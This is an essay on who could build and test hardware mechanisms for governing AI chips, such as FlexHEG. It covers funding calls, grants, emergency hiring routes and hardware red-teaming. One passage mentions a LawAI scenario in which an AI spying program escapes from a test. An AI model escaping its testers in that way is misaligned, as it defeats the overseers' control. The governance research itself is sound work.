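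In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on catastrophic risks, expected to award between $2 million and $10 million for technical work on hardware-enabled mechanisms. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invited proposals for prototypes, enclosures, red-teaming, workshops and a new organisation to build FlexHEG. Longview wanted mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years, so it preferred firmware updates and add-on parts to anything that required a new chip. The mechanisms had to work with current hardware, specifically Nvidia's leading processors.

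Besides location checks and offline licensing, Longview asked for sensors that infer a chip's workload from its power use or heat, and for bandwidth limiters, which restrict how fast data can leave a machine. Limiters make large models slow to steal. Copying a 500-gigabyte model takes almost six days at one megabyte a second and nearly two months at 100 kilobytes a second. Any competent programmer can set such a limit in software, but an insider who controls the software could remove it, so Longview also proposed contests in which some teams build limiters and others try to get past them.

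Longview wanted enclosures that would work against a "covert" adversary, one that will break the rules but badly wants to avoid being caught. It thought that governments could check ordinary companies without special hardware, and that no enclosure was likely to stop a state that did not care about being caught. The engineers would have to decide whether to seal a single chip, a circuit board, a tray or a whole rack, and make the design work with both air and liquid cooling.

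Longview made it easy to apply by asking for at most 300 words, recommending that applicants spend less than an hour on them, and offering to help promising applicants write a research plan or find collaborators. This makes sense if the funder believes that suitable engineers exist but have never approached a foundation. Longview also thought the big chip makers might design any mechanism that governments eventually used, so each applicant had to explain how outside work would influence those companies.

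### The organisation that was to build FlexHEG

The most ambitious item was a focused research organisation, a temporary non-profit with full-time staff and one technology to build. Ammann and Dalrymple had recommended using public money to fund the same model or a DARPA-style programme. Longview considered a first grant of $2 million to $10 million and hoped for working FlexHEGs within two to three years. It looked for founders who had worked in industry on hardware design, manufacturing and security, and had helped build complex, security-critical systems.

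That budget was tight. If one person-year costs $250,000 with overheads, $10 million buys 40 person-years and $2 million buys eight. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the four FlexHEG projects add up to at least 42 person-years, so the founders would have had to raise more money while hiring. An architect with a permanent job at a chip company might well have hesitated to take that on.

Longview Philanthropy has closed the call but does not appear to have published the grants it made. Its private *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, some of which may work on hardware. Longview does not name them publicly and offers the fund's report to people considering donations above $100,000. In a later post about its funds, Longview said it had "helped catalyze" the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025, which suggests that it funded some work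 in the field. It also said that private reporting allows it to support confidential projects.

There is no public sign that anyone has founded the research organisation. It could exist without having been announced, since a team first funded in late 2025 would not have to deliver a working device to Longview before late 2027. If it doesn't exist, that is evidence of a shortage of engineers only if the reason is that no founders came forward. Longview may instead have found the plan too expensive or preferred smaller projects.

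### Where $4.1 million went in 2024

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists the recipients of an earlier FlexHEG funding round. The fund's advisers recommended the grants to three funders: Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson.

| Recipient | Type | Recommended grant |
|---|---|---|
| Earendil, two projects | Company | $1,342,000 |
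| Amodo Design | Company | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | University | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | Company | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | Universities | $233,000 |
| Mila | Research institute | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | $22,000 |

The three companies account for about three-quarters of the money. The fund warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons, so these sums may not all have been paid. The grants were general support for either the whole recipient or a named project, and the fund did not say how many engineers each grant would support.

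The funders had expected to give between $1 million and $4 million and gave $4.1 million. If hardly anyone could do the work, they would more likely have struggled to spend the minimum. But the selection method favours projects that excite at least one adviser, even if the others are lukewarm, so the total does not show that all the recipients were strong. It is also a small test, because at $250,000 per person-year, $4.1 million pays for about 16 person-years, two-fifths of the lowest estimate for FlexHEG.

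The money could still make a big difference to a small company. At the salaries TamperSec advertised, $461,000 would cover three engineers in San Francisco for a year, or at least five in London, before overheads and equipment. Grants to start-ups suit work that has to end in a product. But the recipient has a financial interest in the result, so someone else should tell officials how secure the product is.

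### Calling experts into government in a crisis

In November 2025, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposed that the US government choose and clear outside experts in advance, then call on them if AI caused a national security emergency. LawAI argues that employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much, and that people who work in industry keep their knowledge more current.

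Most of the tasks that LawAI gives its engineering and hardware group involve software, such as tracing how a running model uses computing power or returning it to an earlier version. The two chip tasks are activating controls such as location verification and deploying kill switches, and both depend on somebody having built the controls years earlier. LawAI imagines seven crises, four of which would need this group, including one in which an AI spying program escapes from a test. None of the seven involves smuggled chips or a stolen hardware key.

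LawAI considers three legal routes into government especially promising:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow staff from universities and non-profits and share the cost of their salaries. It excludes for-profit companies, and therefore Nvidia.
- Expert and consultant appointments are open to company employees, but the appointee may not do work that the agency's regular staff already do. At BIS this might rule out licence applications and still allow tests of a chip's security.
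- Schedule A, a set of exceptions to competitive hiring, gives appointees more freedom in what they do. It has no arrangement for sharing salary costs.

Each route routinely takes three to six months, which is too slow for an emergency and awkward even for planned work. If an appointment took six months, the expert would have about a month left to help with Commerce's 210-day report under the Chip Security Act.

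Security clearances can take even longer. LawAI puts the usual wait at several months for Secret and between six months and more than a year for Top Secret with access to compartmented information. Applicants who have used illegal drugs in the past year often fail, even if the drug was marijuana and their state allows it. Investigation costs start a little above $5,000 per person, so an agency could afford to clear a few dozen engineers before it needed them.

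Conflict-of-interest rules are another obstacle. An engineer would probably not sell years of Nvidia stock to serve for three weeks, and limits on what former officials may work on can outlast the job. LawAI recommends making these engineers Special Government Employees, who serve no more than 130 days a year and may keep receiving pay from their usual employer. This status relaxes some of the rules but not all, and an Nvidia employee would still not be a neutral judge of an Nvidia chip. A university engineer would be a better choice for that task, and existing law already allows agencies to borrow one.

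The employer may not want to release the engineer, either. If an attacker found a way to forge attestation reports on every H100, Nvidia would need its firmware engineers at least as much as the government did.

Contracts avoid some of these difficulties. The government could keep experts on a retainer and pay only for the hours they work, much as FEMA arranges supplies before a hurricane. LawAI thinks federally funded research centres, such as those run by RAND and MITRE, are probably the easiest source of help in the near term. But an agency needs enough in-house expertise to supervise contractors, who are not allowed to make the government's decisions, so a retainer would not replace the permanent engineers that BIS has requested in its budget.

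LawAI's main proposal was a national AI reserve corps with regular joint exercises, which did not yet exist and had no members. The Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024, but a number of them later resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, had slightly more than 20 staff when LawAI wrote, with expertise in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. LawAI does not report how many of the staff in either group, if any, were hardware engineers.

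A reserve would be most useful for diagnosing a flaw in chips already in use. Designing a new counter takes years of continuous work, so it can't be done in 130-day stints.

### Fellows, professors and part-time advisers

Fellowships recruit people more slowly but give them time to learn the subject. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, accepted its largest group of year-long visitors in 2025. Alumni of its programmes went on to places such as Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. The programmes are general, so their size is little evidence of how many hardware engineers they attract. GovAI plans to adapt them for careers outside research and policy, which could make them more attractive to engineers.

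Wayne Tee's fellowship at Pivotal Research has already produced a working piece of hardware security, the H200 fingerprints. The project suited a fellowship because it needed only rented chips and had a clear result. A fellow on leave from a chip company could do similar work but might hesitate to publish a flaw in the employer's product, while an engineer from a rival company would be tempted to publicize it.

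Universities offer more equipment and independence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has set up the *Hardware AI Governance Lab*, which combines specialists in computer architecture with governance researchers. A grant can also redirect a professor's existing group. The 2024 FlexHEG round included about $1 million in recommended grants to four American universities, enough for roughly ten student-years if a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year. Such a group could attack existing chips or test how an enclosure handles heat. It would be less suited to making a product that must last for years in a data centre, because students graduate and professors need publications.

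Workshops may be the cheapest way to find these people. Vincent Immler contributed to the paper that O'Gara and colleagues based on their 2024 workshop. He works at Oregon State University, which received funding in the FlexHEG round held in the same half-year. The fund did not name the researchers it supported, so the connection may be a coincidence.

Engineers who advise in their spare time are harder to count because they usually do so informally. They are suited to quick checks of a proposal, but their contracts may forbid them to discuss the details that would help most.

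### Paying people to break the hardware

Red-teaming is easier to buy than design work because it has a specific target and can have a fixed end date. At the 2023 Hot Chips conference on processor design, the developers of an enclave called TrustForge described a test they had arranged with In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, and the security company Blue Bastion. The attackers had full access to the design for three months and found no vulnerabilities. The developers also worked with Princeton on a mathematical proof of the design's security, and that work revealed no vulnerabilities either.

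Full access is a great advantage that the IBM and Ohio State team lacked. But this is the developers' own account of their product, and a clean result may mean either that the enclave was strong or that the attackers were weak. A buyer could tell the difference by hiding a few known flaws in the design and checking how many the attackers found.

Longview was willing to pay for dedicated teams, closed contests between vetted experts, or contests open to anyone. It prioritized the parts that most mechanisms depend on, such as secure boot and the memory that holds secret keys, and especially flaws in them that a manufacturer cannot patch after making the chip. An open contest would attract attackers grant-makers had never heard of, while a dedicated team would be better for slow, expensive physical attacks.

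The main conflict of interest arises when the manufacturer pays the testers. The manufacturer can choose a lenient firm or prevent publication, and a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. If a foundation or a government paid instead, the testers would be freer to publish but would need the manufacturer's permission to see the design.

### What AI tools can take over

Better AI could reduce how many people each of these routes has to supply. Chip design and firmware consist largely of code, so tools that write code should help. The 2026 evidence on hardware work is more modest than the claims about programming in general. In the University of Waterloo's *Simantic scales from Waterloo startup to global AI hardware innovator*, Hong, a founder of Simantic, says that AI can already help write hardware and firmware code, but that testing "remains largely manual and dependent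 on physical devices". Simantic sells simulations in which engineers and AI systems can test a design before it is manufactured, so Hong has a commercial reason to describe testing as the bottleneck. The description does, however, fit how hardware engineers have long worked.

OpenAI has some of the best AI models in the world and a hardware team that makes its own design tools, but it still advertised for experienced people to check that its AI chips work correctly (*Design Verification Engineer*, undated). OpenAI may need fewer of them than it would without AI, though the advertisement doesn't show how many fewer. It does show that OpenAI had not fully automated the job when it advertised, and that it was competing for people whom hardware governance also needs.

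Hardware security is probably harder to automate than ordinary verification. A verification engineer checks that a chip does what its specification requires, while an attacker looks for things it does that nobody specified, such as drawing slightly more power when a bit of the secret key is a one. A simulation will not show this unless its author modelled the chip's power use in enough detail. Simulation also cannot fully establish whether a drill will set off a physical sensor or whether an enclosure will stay cool.

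Language models helped Tee and Happel write their fingerprinting program, but someone still has to test it by attacking it, and a smuggler can use the same models to look for a way to defeat it.

The amount of labour AI could save depends on which tasks it speeds up. Suppose that writing code takes up a third of the work on FlexHEG's enclosure and guarantee processor, and that AI halves it. The 14 to 54 person-years in Petrie and Aarne's estimates would fall to roughly 12 to 45. If AI also halved the testing and everything else, the range would fall to roughly 7 to 27. Researchers could usefully test AI's effect by asking two teams to design the same licensing circuit, one with AI tools and one without, then recording their hours and having independent attackers look for flaws in both designs.

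### How to recognise a shortage of people

The unpublished results of Longview's call could largely settle whether the limit was people or money. It was people if Longview had $10 million available and spent only $2 million because few applicants could do the work, and money if it turned good teams away when the budget ran out. Longview also knows whether any experienced engineers offered to found the FlexHEG organisation and, if so, why they did not go ahead.

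Job searches can provide similar evidence if the terms are good enough to rule out other explanations. If BIS advertised for a hardware-security engineer at the pay its proposed hiring law would allow, dropped the requirement for export-licensing experience, and still found no qualified applicant in a year, that would be strong evidence of a shortage. If BIS filled the post this way within weeks, the old pay or requirements had been the obstacle.

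If a fully staffed team builds a licence check that works on an FPGA but cannot get Nvidia to sign the firmware for a real AI chip, the work is more likely limited by access than by a shortage of engineers. A government could test this by using a defence contract to open the design files to outside teams. If those teams then made rapid progress, that would show they had needed access more than recruits.

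The answer may also differ by specialty. Longview could have received twenty good proposals for location checks, which need network engineers and programmers, and none for a liquid-cooled enclosure. If a funder published its applications by specialty, including the unsuccessful ones, universities and fellowship programmes would know which engineers to look for.
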